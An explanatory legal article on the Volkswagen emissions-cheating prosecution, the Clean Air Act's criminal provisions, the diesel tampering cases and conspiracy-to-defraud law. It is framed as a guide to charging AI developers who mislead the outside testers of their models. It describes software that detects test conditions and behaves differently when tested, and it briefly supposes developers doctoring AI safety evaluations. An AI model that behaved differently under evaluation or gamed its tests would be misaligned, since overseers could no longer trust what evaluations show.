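# Fraud, false-statement and Clean Air Act charges against companies that cheat regulators

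## The Volkswagen case and the charges it produced

Between 2009 and 2015, the German carmaker Volkswagen AG sold more than half a million diesel vehicles in the United States with software that got them through the government's emissions tests and then weakened their pollution controls on the road. The company pleaded guilty in a federal court in Detroit in early 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* (2017) lists three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice, and importing merchandise by means of false statements. Volkswagen also agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty. Selling a car that cheats its emissions test was not among the charges because it is not a federal crime. Title II of the Clean Air Act, which governs vehicles and engines, provides only civil penalties. Prosecutors instead charged Volkswagen for its lies and for destroying records about them.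 A similar problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers give their models to outside testers and could mislead them.

### How a vehicle gets its certificate

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits what new vehicles may emit, including nitrogen oxides (NOx). No manufacturer may sell a new vehicle in the United States or import one without a certificate of conformity, which is EPA's approval for a given model year and group of vehicles. The *Third Superseding Information*, with which the U.S. Department of Justice charged Volkswagen in January 2017, describes how manufacturers apply for the certificate. The manufacturer runs the Federal Test Procedures, whose details EPA publishes, and then submits a written application with the results and a description of the engine, fuel system and emission controls.

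EPA's *Testing at the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory* explains that automakers do most of the testing at their own facilities, while the agency audits their data and repeats the tests on some of the vehicles. In a filing about its paperwork requirements, EPA put the share it retests at 10% to 15%. During a test, the car runs on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, while a driver follows a set schedule of speeds. Because the schedules are public, an engineer knows in advance what the car's sensors will register during a test.

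The written application is supposed to disclose what the treadmill test cannot reveal. An engine's computer may adjust the emission controls according to temperature, vehicle speed, engine RPM or some other reading, and any part of the design that does this is an auxiliary emission control device. Such devices are often legitimate. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. These cover cases where the federal test already substantially includes those conditions, where the vehicle needs the device to avoid damage or an accident, or where the device does no more than starting the engine requires.

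EPA therefore asks manufacturers to account for every such device. EPA's *Information requirements* (2011), the regulation in force during the scheme, required the application to list each device, the readings it sensed and the functions it controlled. If a device made the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer had to justify it in detail and explain why it was not a defeat device. The request for a certificate, signed by an authorized representative, had to state that the vehicles complied with all applicable regulations. EPA could also demand any further information it needed to confirm that a vehicle had no defeat device, and the manufacturer had 15 business days to answer.

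An agency that retests only a fraction of vehicles, on a public schedule, depends heavily on the company to tell the truth in that file. But the file also gives prosecutors signed and dated statements that they can compare with what the company's employees knew at the time.

California requires a second approval. Its air regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues its own certificates, known as executive orders, under standards at least as strict as EPA's. CARB also reviews a manufacturer's onboard diagnostics (OBD), the system that detects emission-control faults and lights a warning, and the manufacturer includes CARB's conclusion in its application to EPA. A false statement made in California could therefore support a federal certificate.

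### The deception and its audiences

Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for the US market in 2006, as NOx limits were tightening. The Jetta diesel had to meet a limit of 0.07 grams per mile, while diesel cars under the previous standard could emit 1.25, according to EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations*, which cautions that the two programs are hard to compare directly. Supervisors concluded that they could not build an engine that both met the limit and attracted enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognized the published driving schedules. When it detected a test, the car ran in a mode that satisfied the NOx standard. At other times, the car ran with much weaker controls and emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount, according to the company's account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. EPA and CARB put the figure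 at up to 40. A later version also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi built a different defeat device for its larger engines, which injected less of a NOx-reducing fluid in ordinary driving. In all, about 585,000 vehicles carried such software.

Volkswagen employees deceived EPA first, describing the emission controls in detail in meetings with its staff but leaving out the software. The company's applications carried a signed statement that, to the best of its "information and belief", its emission-control designs would not cause pollution posing an unreasonable risk to public health, except as the standards allowed. That wording protects a company that makes an honest mistake, but gives little protection to one whose supervisors ordered the software. EPA and CARB relied on these applications when they issued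 the certificates, and Volkswagen later admitted that its supervisors knew the agencies would have refused had they known about the software.

Volkswagen gave CARB the same assurances and later made further false statements to it. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesels emitted up to about 40 times the permitted NOx on the road. CARB, working with EPA, asked the company why. In October 2014 employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues. The following March, Audi employees told CARB that their larger engines did not share the problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models a day later. On August 19, 2015, a Volkswagen employee ended the concealment by telling CARB, against supervisors' instructions, that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road.

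Volkswagen's deception of US customs officers and car buyers also mattered to the charges. Customs officers admitted the cars because their engine labels falsely declared that they complied with emissions standards. The company marketed the cars to buyers as "clean diesel" and later told them that a software update would improve their cars, without mentioning that the update also made the defeat device better at detecting a test.

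### Three counts, with three objects inside the first

A count is a single charge within a charging document. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to all three of the counts against it.

| Count | Statute | Who was deceived or obstructed | The lie or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: conspiracy | 18 U.S.C. § 371 | EPA and US buyers | An agreement, from 2006 to 2015, to pass the diesels off as meeting US emissions standards |
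| Two: obstruction of justice | 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c) | A federal grand jury and EPA, in their proceedings | Destroying and concealing company records in August and September 2015 |
| Three: entry of goods by false statement | 18 U.S.C. § 542 | US customs | Importing the vehicles from 2009 to 2015 with false claims of compliance |

Count one is more crowded than the table suggests. A conspiracy has an object, meaning the crime or deception that its members agree to carry out, and prosecutors gave this one three:

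- **Defrauding the United States.** The agreement was to obstruct EPA's work of setting and enforcing emissions standards "by deceitful or dishonest means". This object does not depend on anyone losing money.
- **Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343).** The agreement was to use electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through material falsehoods. The customers who paid for "clean diesel" cars supplied the money.
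- **False statements under the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. § 7413(c)(2)(A)).** The agreement was to put material falsehoods into documents that the act requires, or to leave material information out of them.

A single application for a certificate could serve all three, because it misled the agency, it made sales possible, and the act required the company to file it. The U.S. Department of Justice cited only two specific steps in furtherance of the conspiracy, an April 2008 application for the first diesel Jettas and an October 2013 application for the 2013 models.

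No count charges the pollution itself. EPA's list of the provisions that Volkswagen broke begins with the bans on defeat devices and on selling vehicles without a valid certificate, and neither violation is among the charges. Although the charging document describes CARB, California's regulator, as one of the agencies that Volkswagen set out to deceive, the first object of the conspiracy covers only the obstruction of "a lawful function of the federal government", namely EPA's. The lies told to CARB helped to prove the scheme, but no count treats obstructing a state agency as a separate crime.

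Because Volkswagen pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court decided whether each statute covered the conduct. The facts are still about as secure as they get in a criminal case, since the company admitted them in writing and promised not to contradict them. Support for the legal theories, however, has to come from decisions in other cases.

### The terms behind the charges

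A felony is a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. A company convicted of one faces fines and probation instead. Federal felony charges normally come in an indictment, which a grand jury of citizens votes to bring. If the defendant gives up the right to a grand jury, prosecutors can bring the charges themselves in a document called an information. Volkswagen gave up that right as part of its settlement. On the same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*, a grand jury's indictment of six of the company's executives became public.

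Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to do something the law forbids. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly and voluntarily joined the agreement, and that at least one member then took a step to advance it, called an overt act. The plan need not succeed, because the agreement itself is the crime, and the overt act can be as ordinary as submitting a form.

Knowledge, such as awareness that a label was false, is a separate requirement from intent, which concerns what a person was trying to bring about. In the elements that the U.S. Department of Justice set out in the plea agreement, the required mental state differs by charge. The Clean Air Act object requires only that the defendant knowingly made a material false statement or omission in a required document. Wire fraud also requires an intent to defraud. Obstruction requires the most, because the defendant must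 have acted knowingly and corruptly, with the aim of spoiling a record or keeping it out of an official proceeding. An engineer who reports a wrong test result by honest mistake commits none of these crimes.

A false statement is material if it could influence the decision of the person or agency that receives it. The certificate application had to include the company's fax numbers. A wrong fax number could hardly change EPA's decision, but a hidden defeat device plainly could. Materiality requires only that possibility, but Volkswagen's admissions established that the omission actually determined EPA's decision.

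### How a company becomes guilty

These charges depend on the defendant's state of mind. A company has no mind of its own, so US law attributes to it what its employees did and knew. The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Managers at the railroad had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers, so a Detroit dealer paid 18 cents per hundred pounds instead of 23. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that fining the company punished innocent shareholders for other people's crimes. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that a corporation could commit crimes that consist in purposely doing what a statute prohibits, and that prosecutors could attribute to it the knowledge of agents who acted within their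 authority.

The statute in that case explicitly made an employee's act count as the railroad's, but the rule now applies well beyond that statute. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, which federal prosecutors now follow, a company is liable if its agent acted within the scope of the job and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. The company can be liable even if its policy prohibited the conduct or it never received the benefit. The guidance cites a 1985 appeal by Automated Medical Laboratories, which argued that the employee at fault had acted only out of personal ambition. The court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the employee's advancement depended on the company's staying out of trouble with its regulator, the Food and Drug Administration.

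Volkswagen conceded both parts of the test. The six supervisors at the center of the facts it admitted all ranked below its management board, so the guilty plea did not depend on showing that the board knew. An AI company could expect the same treatment, because employees who doctor a safety evaluation to get a model released are still doing their jobs and acting at least partly to benefit their employer.

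The charges may be harder to apply to AI developers. Volkswagen needed a federal agency's permission to sell its cars, signed the statements it made to that agency, brought the cars through customs and took money from individual buyers. An AI developer may be dealing with a federal center that tests models by agreement, or with a state regulator, a foreign institute or a private evaluator, and it may import nothing. Why did prosecutors choose these charges against Volkswagen, and would any of them reach an AI company that misleads the people who test its models?

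## What the Clean Air Act makes a crime

The Clean Air Act creates felonies, one of which carries up to 15 years in prison, but Congress wrote them largely with factories and power plants in mind. Vehicles come under Title II, which lists prohibited acts in 42 U.S.C. § 7522. These include selling new vehicles without a certificate, knowingly disabling a vehicle's emission control, and selling or installing a part if a principal effect of the part is to defeat such a control. The penalties for these acts, set in § 7524, are civil fines. The criminal clauses are in section 113 of the act (42 U.S.C. § 7413(c)), under Title I, which covers stationary sources of pollution.

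Civil fines can still be enormous. In *Testimony of Justin A. Savage*, Savage (2025) told a House subcommittee that inflation adjustments had raised the maximum fine from $25,000 to $59,114 for a manufacturer or dealer who tampers with emission controls, and from $2,500 to $5,911 for anyone else. Savage is a defense lawyer at Sidley and represents the trade association for aftermarket car parts, so his account of the law is an advocate's. Selling a car without a valid certificate carries the manufacturer's rate, and each car is a separate violation. Volkswagen's 585,000 diesels exposed it to a theoretical maximum fine of more than $14 billion, even at the original $25,000 rate, but not to a conviction.

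| Conduct | Provision | Maximum consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a new vehicle without a valid certificate | §§ 7522, 7524 | Civil fine |
| Selling or installing a defeat device | §§ 7522, 7524 | Civil fine |
| Knowingly breaking one of a list of requirements, none of them in Title II | § 7413(c)(1) | 5 years in prison |
| Knowingly putting a material falsehood in a required document, or omitting material information from it | § 7413(c)(2)(A) | 2 years in prison |
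| Knowingly tampering with a required monitoring device | § 7413(c)(2)(C) | 2 years in prison |

Prosecutors could bring criminal cases about vehicles under the act only for the offenses in the last two rows of the table. They used the false-document clause against Volkswagen and, from about 2018, the tampering clause against repair shops.

### Where the gap came from

The lack of criminal penalties for mobile-source violations dates from the Clean Air Act of 1970. When Congress amended the act in 1977, a House report noted that "no criminal sanctions were provided for violation of mobile source-related regulations", while the rules for stationary sources carried criminal penalties. *Appellant's Opening Brief* (Bourelly, George and colleagues, 2025) quotes that passage on behalf of Tracy Coiteux, a workshop owner whose appeal became the main test of the tampering clause. The brief also cites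 the Senate's report on the 1990 amendments, which turned several of the act's misdemeanors into felonies. That report listed the titles whose violation would be a crime and left out Title II, which covers mobile sources. Congress evidently knew about the gap when it left it in place in 1990.

It is harder to establish why Congress set different penalties for vehicles. Lobbying by carmakers in 1970 is the obvious possibility, but these reports record only the result. The law firm Sidley calls it "well known" that Representative John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat and longtime ally of the car industry, sought to exempt vehicles from criminal enforcement, but it cites no source. Savage's explanation is that Congress recognized how many people and vehicles the rules would cover. The passage he cites from the 1977 report confirms the difference in penalties but doesn't give that reason for it.

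The gap became news within days of the Volkswagen scandal. Chew (2015), in *Here's some welcome news for Volkswagen*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the "loophole" might prevent the Justice Department from charging the company with breaking pollution law, and that prosecutors were considering charging it with lying to regulators instead. No carmaker had ever faced a criminal case for evading emissions standards. Joan Claybrook, a former federal highway safety chief, argued that the industry would not change until prosecutors could put executives in jail. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut promised a bill to close the loophole. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on legal questions, agreed in 2016 that Title II's emissions standards carried no criminal penalties. Nearly a decade later, Savage testified that Congress had not amended the relevant provisions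 since 1990.

Prosecutors took the route the Journal described. Coiteux's lawyers later told the appeals court that prosecutors had charged Volkswagen and its employees only under Title 18, the general federal criminal code, for covering up the violation and not for the violation itself. That is almost right for the company, whose three counts were all Title 18 offenses, but the third object of the conspiracy in count one was to break the Clean Air Act's own rule against false documents.

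### Lying in a document the act requires

To convict someone under section 113(c)(2)(A), prosecutors must show that the act or its regulations required a document, that the document contained a material falsehood or omission, and that the defendant acted knowingly. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both. An individual can be fined up to $250,000 for a felony. Before 1990, the maximum prison sentence for such a falsehood was six months.

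The application for a certificate of conformity fits this clause closely because EPA's regulations require it and prescribe what it must disclose. An application that described the engine accurately but left out the test-detecting software would still break the law, because the clause covers omissions. Volkswagen's admissions established materiality.

A 1993 EPA memorandum is good evidence that the clause covers documents required by Title II, the part of the Act on vehicles and fuel, although one could object that section 113 was never meant for vehicles. Kathleen Hughes, then acting head of EPA's criminal enforcement lawyers, wrote the memorandum, which Savage attached to his testimony. She said that violations of Title II remained outside the criminal penalties, but that related conduct might not. For example, Title II requires refiners to certify the sulfur content of diesel, and prosecutors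 had previously charged false certifications under the general false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001. After 1990, she wrote, they could use the new two-year felony, which "applies to all CAA reporting and recordkeeping requirements". Her reading carries more weight because defense lawyers rely on the same memorandum for other purposes. It is still an agency's opinion, and Volkswagen's guilty plea left it untested.

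The memorandum also describes several limits that Congress placed on these crimes:

- **Mistakes.** The legislative history states that Congress did not intend to punish "inadvertent errors", and that a polluter must have had notice of the reporting requirement.
- **Orders from above.** An employee who acted knowingly, but in the course of normal duties and on the employer's orders, can avoid conviction unless prosecutors also prove that the violation was willful. Courts have read "knowing and willful" in other statutes to mean intentionally breaking a legal duty that one knows about. A junior engineer told to fill in a false application might have this defense. The supervisor who gave the instruction would have a much harder time claiming it.
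- **Self-audits.** A congressional report recommended against criminal penalties for someone who audits their own compliance in good faith, promptly reports the results and acts to correct the problem. Volkswagen, which improved its defeat device after customers' cars began to have trouble, could hardly have asked for that leniency.

The clause is narrower than the other two objects of Volkswagen's conspiracy. It covers only documents that the Clean Air Act requires, so it would not apply to what the company's employees told EPA officials in meetings, and no AI developer could break it by deceiving a model tester. It is more useful to AI policy as a drafting example. Congress made selling a car built to cheat emissions tests punishable only by civil fines, but made it a felony to lie about the car in a mandatory filing. It could do the same for any product whose maker has to submit such filings.

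### From smokestacks to check-engine lights

The false-document clause is little use against repair shops, because they do not apply to EPA for certificates. Hughes made the same point in 1993, writing that dealers and repair shops that tampered with emission systems "still can not be prosecuted criminally" because the vehicle regulations require only manufacturers to certify compliance.

Prosecutors eventually found a different route in section 113(c)(2)(C), which covers "any monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed" under the act. It is a crime to knowingly tamper with such a device, make its readings false or fail to install it. The offense dates from 1970, and the 1990 amendments raised it from a misdemeanor to a felony. For decades prosecutors used it against industrial plants. In one Massachusetts case they charged a power plant manager who was responsible for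 calibrating the plant's continuous emissions monitor and had told employees to tamper with it. According to Sidley, EPA also used the clause against plant owners who manipulated smokestack tests by not running the plant under normal conditions. Volkswagen did something very similar on the dynamometer, but a carmaker's cheating on such tests falls under Title II, while a factory owner who cleans up only for the test can face a felony charge under section 113.

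The clause came to be applied to vehicles because of "deleting and tuning", a practice popular with owners of diesel pickups. A delete removes or blocks part of the pollution controls, which saves fuel and reduces maintenance. The truck's onboard diagnostics then detect the change, turn on the check-engine light and may put the truck into "limp mode", which can limit it to as little as 5 miles per hour. A tune reprograms the diagnostics to accept the change. EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the controls from about 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade, adding 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides to the air.

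Prosecutors argued that the diagnostics were a "monitoring device," so the tune was a felony. The delete, which releases the pollution, remained a civil matter. An EPA agent acknowledged at Coiteux's trial that a delete without a tune was not a crime.

The theory first appeared in 2018. Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Criminal Theory in Clean Air Act Breaks New Ground* (2019), a column by Savage and other lawyers at Sidley, describes two of the early cases. In Pennsylvania, prosecutors alleged that Rockwater Northeast, which hauled wastewater for gas drillers, had stripped the controls from 30 heavy trucks and disabled their diagnostics, and that a garage had issued false inspection certificates. Five people pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The Colorado case involved six trucks, only four of which the company had disclosed to EPA. The lawyers thought a case over so few trucks was an odd use of prosecutors'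 time unless the government wanted to send a message. They also noted that nothing in the wording limited the theory to workshops, so prosecutors could try it against a manufacturer.

In a third case from 2018, prosecutors charged a San Diego company, Diamond Environmental Services, but later had to ask the court to dismiss the case because the regulations had not required diagnostics on its trucks. EPA's diagnostics requirements for the smaller heavy-duty trucks begin with the 2005 model year, so tampering with the diagnostics on an older one could not be tampering with a required device.

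EPA nevertheless made aftermarket defeat devices a national enforcement priority in 2019, during President Trump's first term. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) reports 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, and 17 criminal cases with $5.6 million in penalties and 54 months of prison time. With criminal cases at about 9% of the total, EPA was still treating tampering mostly as a civil offense, but shop owners could no longer assume they would avoid criminal charges.

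### United States v. Coiteux

Tracy Coiteux and her husband owned a repair shop in Ridgefield, Washington. She kept the books and, according to her lawyers, never removed a truck's emissions controls herself but helped install software tunes afterwards. Federal agents searched the shop in January 2021. A grand jury indicted the couple that May on one count of conspiracy and eleven of tampering with a monitoring device. Her husband pleaded guilty. She went to trial, and in May 2024 the jury convicted her on every count. Judge Benjamin Settle sentenced her to four years of probation and a $10,000 penalty.

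Settle ruled before trial that diagnostics were a monitoring device as a matter of law and instructed the jurors accordingly, so the jury never decided that question, which was central to the case. Coiteux appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025), a law firm's commentary sympathetic to her side, hers was the first appeal to test the theory.

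Coiteux's lawyers argued that "any monitoring device" has a technical meaning in the act. They counted almost 80 uses of "monitor" and related words in Title I, all about emissions or data on emissions. Diagnostics check whether the parts that control emissions are working, rather than measuring what comes out of the tailpipe. Settle refused her a new trial in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024), relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. The order also quoted a 1998 appeals court opinion that such systems "monitor, control, and record the emissions released by automobile engines". Her lawyers replied, with some justification, that the Senate report on which that remark was based describes the systems only as monitoring emissions control equipment.

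The government still had the better of this argument. A judge in Virginia observed in *United States v. Long* (2024) that the clause covers "any" monitoring device, so it is not limited to devices that measure emissions. Eric Schaeffer, who ran EPA's civil enforcement office from 1997 to 2002, told the same House subcommittee as Savage that factories, too, commonly monitor operating conditions rather than emissions (*Testimony of Eric Schaeffer*, 2025). Arnold & Porter's own commentary describes one such factory monitor, which tracks the pressure across a scrubber. If that counts as a monitoring device, it is hard to see why a sensor that checks a truck's exhaust treatment would not.

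The defense's strongest point concerned the phrase "required to be maintained." The act requires manufacturers to install diagnostics in light vehicles, and it requires states with especially dirty air to run programs that inspect those diagnostics. Her lawyers argued that it never requires anyone to maintain them. Elsewhere the act does specify who must maintain something. For example, it allows EPA to make the owner of a pollution source "install, use, and maintain" monitoring equipment, but that provision excludes vehicle manufacturers who are subject to Title II's own reporting rules.

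Settle's order does not really answer this, because it describes the crime as tampering with "any monitoring device required under the entire CAA" and leaves out the words about maintenance. Coiteux's lawyers complained that the judge in *Long* had made the same omission, and that a Missouri judge, in *United States v. Carroll* (2024), had apparently treated a duty to install as a duty to maintain. Both of those rulings cited Settle's, so the three district court rulings in the government's favor were not fully independent.

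EPA's career lawyers found "multiple respects" in which the law required diagnostics to be maintained, according to an internal memo quoted in CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. They argued that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards "thereafter in everyday use" and not only when new. The wording also gives them some support, because the clause punishes failing to install a monitoring device as well as tampering with one, so Congress does not seem to have seen installing and maintaining as wholly separate duties. But a general purpose is a weak basis for a felony charge when the text makes the crime depend on a specific requirement. Savage argued that if such a duty existed, a driver who ignored a check-engine light might be breaching it. The example is overdrawn, because the clause requires tampering or something like it, but it does raise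 the question of who has to maintain the diagnostics.

**The structure of the act.** Prosecutors relied on the words "under this chapter", which refer to the whole Clean Air Act, including Title II. Elsewhere in section 113, Congress wrote "other than subchapter II" when it wanted to exclude vehicles, but it did not do so here. Coiteux's lawyers answered that the exclusion was unnecessary because Title II had no criminal penalties of its own to conflict with. They pointed out that section 113 authorizes EPA to refer criminal cases to the Justice Department, and to pay informants, for violations of several titles but not Title II. It would be strange to create a crime but withhold the usual means of pursuing it, or to cap a mechanic's civil fine at $2,500 a vehicle but allow two years in prison for the same act. Arnold & Porter thought the oddest result was that altering a warning light would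 be a felony, while removing the pollution controls or selling thousands of uncertified cars would not.

Taken to its limit, the structural argument would mean that section 113's criminal clauses never apply to anything under Title II, which would exclude Volkswagen's false applications as well as the workshop cases. Coiteux's lawyers did not need to go that far, and the 1993 memorandum they cited supports applying those clauses to false certifications. Their points about monitoring and maintenance do not apply to a clause about documents. Arnold & Porter attacks the tampering theory but describes misrepresenting compliance to the government as "a core criminal act" under section 113(c).

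**Fair notice.** The Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair warning of what it forbids, and under the "rule of lenity" courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor. Coiteux could show that EPA told its own lawyers in 1993 that repair shops could not be prosecuted, and that the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2016 that Title II had no criminal penalties. In December 2020, EPA issued its public alert describing diagnostics tampering as a crime. Savage dates her conduct to between 2018 and 2020.

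Settle replied that "knowingly" requires only that a defendant know the facts of what she is doing, not that it is illegal. That is the normal rule, but it doesn't answer the objection about notice, because a person can know she is reprogramming a truck and still have had no warning that the government would call it a felony. The notice argument looks strong for conduct before the alert and weaker for conduct after it, when EPA was publicizing the crackdown with fact sheets and posters.

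### The Justice Department abandons the theory

Coiteux's lawyers filed their brief in July 2025, and it persuaded Adam Gustafson, then the senior official in the Justice Department's environment division. According to CBS News, Gustafson had approved at least some of the pending indictments but changed his mind after the argument about maintenance surfaced. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming diesel mechanic who had served seven months in prison for conspiring to violate the Clean Air Act by disabling emission controls. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had pressed for the pardon, calling the prosecution "weaponized". Gustafson then began asking prosecutors to justify their remaining cases.

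On January 21, 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memo ordering them to bring no more of these cases and drop the pending ones. The order affected more than a dozen prosecutions and more than 20 investigations. EPA's new head of enforcement, Jeffrey Hall, also told his staff to stop pursuing such cases. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer in the environment division, called the memo "essentially a confession of error", meaning a formal admission that the government should not have won. The solicitor general normally decides whether to confess error, and Mergen doubted that the department had applied its usual rigor.

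On the day of the memo, prosecutors asked Settle to dismiss the case against Coiteux. According to the docket in *United States v. Coiteux et al*, a case tracker kept by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), the Ninth Circuit sent the case back on February 26 so that Settle could consider the request. On March 2 he dismissed the case with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring the charges again. The appeals court did not decide whether her lawyers were right.

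CBS News, which saw the Justice Department's memo, described it as covering the sale of defeat devices. In a more precise public statement, quoted in Guillén's *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* (2026), the department said it will no longer bring criminal charges "under the Clean Air Act" based on "tampering with onboard diagnostic devices in motor vehicles", but will still bring civil cases "when appropriate". Cowboy State Daily's *Department Of Justice Halts Federal Diesel 'Delete' Prosecutions* (2026) presents both descriptions. They differ little in practice for a workshop or a parts seller, because the tampering clause was the only Clean Air Act crime that fitted what they did.

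Neither the public statement nor the parts of the memo that CBS News reported mention false certification documents or any charge outside the Clean Air Act, such as conspiracy to defraud the United States or wire fraud. On the face of the policy, a carmaker that hid a defeat device from EPA today could still face every charge that Volkswagen did.

The department's conduct since then fits that narrow reading. Less than a month after the announcement, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a tampering conviction in a case that also involved several unrelated crimes, according to National Law Review. The defendant had not challenged the Clean Air Act theory, so the ruling does not settle it. In eastern Washington, a defense filing indicated that prosecutors would seek a new indictment in a case involving both tampering and smuggling, rather than drop the case.

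Defendants whose cases were already over have also benefited. On March 12, 2026, a court in Washington, D.C., released a parts company, Rudy's Performance Parts, from its probation and remaining criminal fines, according to its lawyers at Sidley (2026). On July 3 Trump pardoned nine more people. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén 2026) lists what they had done. An Oregon man had tampered with at least 13 trucks owned by his logistics company. Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 defeat devices. Another North Carolina man had sold over 14,000, and kept selling them after EPA warned him in 2015 that he was breaking the law. Not all of them were small operators who didn't know they were breaking the law, although the 2015 warning was presumably about civil penalties rather than prosecution.

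The civil ban remains in force. On June 29, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, "Freedom to Fix", telling EPA to clarify which repairs people may make to their own vehicles and to consider giving low priority to civil cases against individuals who try in good faith to restore their vehicles. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) concludes that the memorandum and EPA's response changed little. EPA has long allowed repairs when the owner has a reasonable basis for thinking they won't increase emissions. Its 2020 policy excludes diagnostics from that allowance, and the agency has not withdrawn the exclusion.

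Congress could settle the matter either way. Blumenthal's promised bill would have made cheating by manufacturers a crime, while Lummis has championed legislation to end EPA's power to regulate vehicle emissions. Unless Congress changes the text, Blanche's memo binds only the current department. National Law Review notes that the act has a five-year limitation period, so a later administration could revive the theory and charge tampering that is happening now. The first appeals court to hear a challenge to such a case would have to decide what "required to be maintained" means.

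## Conspiracy to defraud the United States

The Justice Department's retreat in 2026 concerned only the Clean Air Act. The general conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371, provides the charge that most closely fits cheating a regulator. The statute makes it a felony for two or more people to conspire to defraud the federal government or one of its agencies "in any manner or for any purpose". Defrauding the United States was the first object of Volkswagen's conspiracy, and conspiracy to defraud was the only charge prosecutors brought against the aircraft maker Boeing in 2021.

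### Two crimes in one statute

Section 371 creates two separate crimes. The offense clause forbids agreements to commit a federal crime defined in another statute, so prosecutors must identify that crime. In Volkswagen's case, they identified wire fraud and the Clean Air Act's false-document felony.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* (2020) explains that, under the defraud clause, the underlying misconduct does not have to be a federal crime. Volkswagen supervisors who agreed to hide a civil violation from EPA had therefore agreed to commit a felony, even though the violation could lead only to fines.

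The maximum prison sentence under either clause is five years. The limitation period starts with the last overt act, so prosecutors in 2017 could charge an agreement dating from 2006. An engineer who acts alone in deceiving an agency may be guilty of making a false statement, but not of conspiracy.

### How the Supreme Court defined "defraud"

Congress passed the statute in 1867 but did not say whether a scheme could defraud the United States without costing it money. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Moses Haas v. William Henkel* (1910). Prosecutors alleged that Moses Haas and others had plotted with a statistician at the Department of Agriculture to obtain its cotton crop figures before publication and to have the department issue false ones. The reports affected the market price of cotton, and prosecutors alleged that the plotters meant to speculate on them. Haas argued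 that a fraud on the United States had to cause it a financial loss.

The court disagreed. It held that the statute covered "any conspiracy for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating the lawful function" of a government department. The department in that case existed partly to publish accurate figures, and a false report would defeat that purpose even if the Treasury lost no money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *923. 18 U.S.C. § 371*, an archived manual for prosecutors, still treats the quoted passage as central.

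Read literally, those words would make almost any organized resistance to the government a felony, and prosecutors soon read them that way. They charged thirteen people who had distributed handbills urging men not to register for the draft under the Selective Service Act of 1917. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the convictions in *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924). Chief Justice Taft wrote that the crime required deceit, a question the court had not needed to consider in the cotton case because nobody there had disputed that there was deceit. To defraud the United States meant to cheat it of money or property, or to obstruct one of its lawful functions "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest". The defendants had defied the government openly and deceived no one.

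In *Dennis v. United States* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court applied that definition to facts much closer to Volkswagen's. The National Labor Relations Board served only unions whose officers had sworn they were not Communists. Prosecutors alleged that a group of union officers and members had conspired to obtain the board's services by filing false affidavits. The court held 7 to 2 that this was a conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases. But it also found that the trial judge had wrongly denied the defense access to grand jury testimony. Like a carmaker seeking a certificate, the union wanted something a federal agency gave only to applicants who met its conditions.

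The defendants in *Dennis* also argued, unsuccessfully, that the oath requirement was unconstitutional. Three years later, in a false-statement case about the same kind of affidavit, the U.S. Supreme Court followed *Dennis* and held that the constitutionality of the requirement was "legally irrelevant" to the conviction. A company can challenge a disclosure rule it believes is unlawful, but it can't evade the rule by lying in the filing.

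### Who counts as the United States

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tanner v. United States* (1987) set the most important limit on the clause's scope. Seminole Electric, a Florida power cooperative, had borrowed more than $1.1 billion to build a power plant, and the federal government had guaranteed the loan. A federal agency could inspect the work and had to approve some of the contracts. Seminole's procurement manager helped a friend, with whom he had private business dealings, win two road contracts worth about $1.6 million. Prosecutors argued that defrauding Seminole also defrauded the United States because the government backed the loan and supervised the project.

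The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument because the words of the statute did not support it. A private company does not become "the United States" by taking federal money under federal supervision. But as the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Alga Hope, Jr* (1988) explains, the Supreme Court accepted the narrower theory that conspirators can defraud the government through a third party. For example, they might feed false information to a private company, intending it to pass that information on to an agency.

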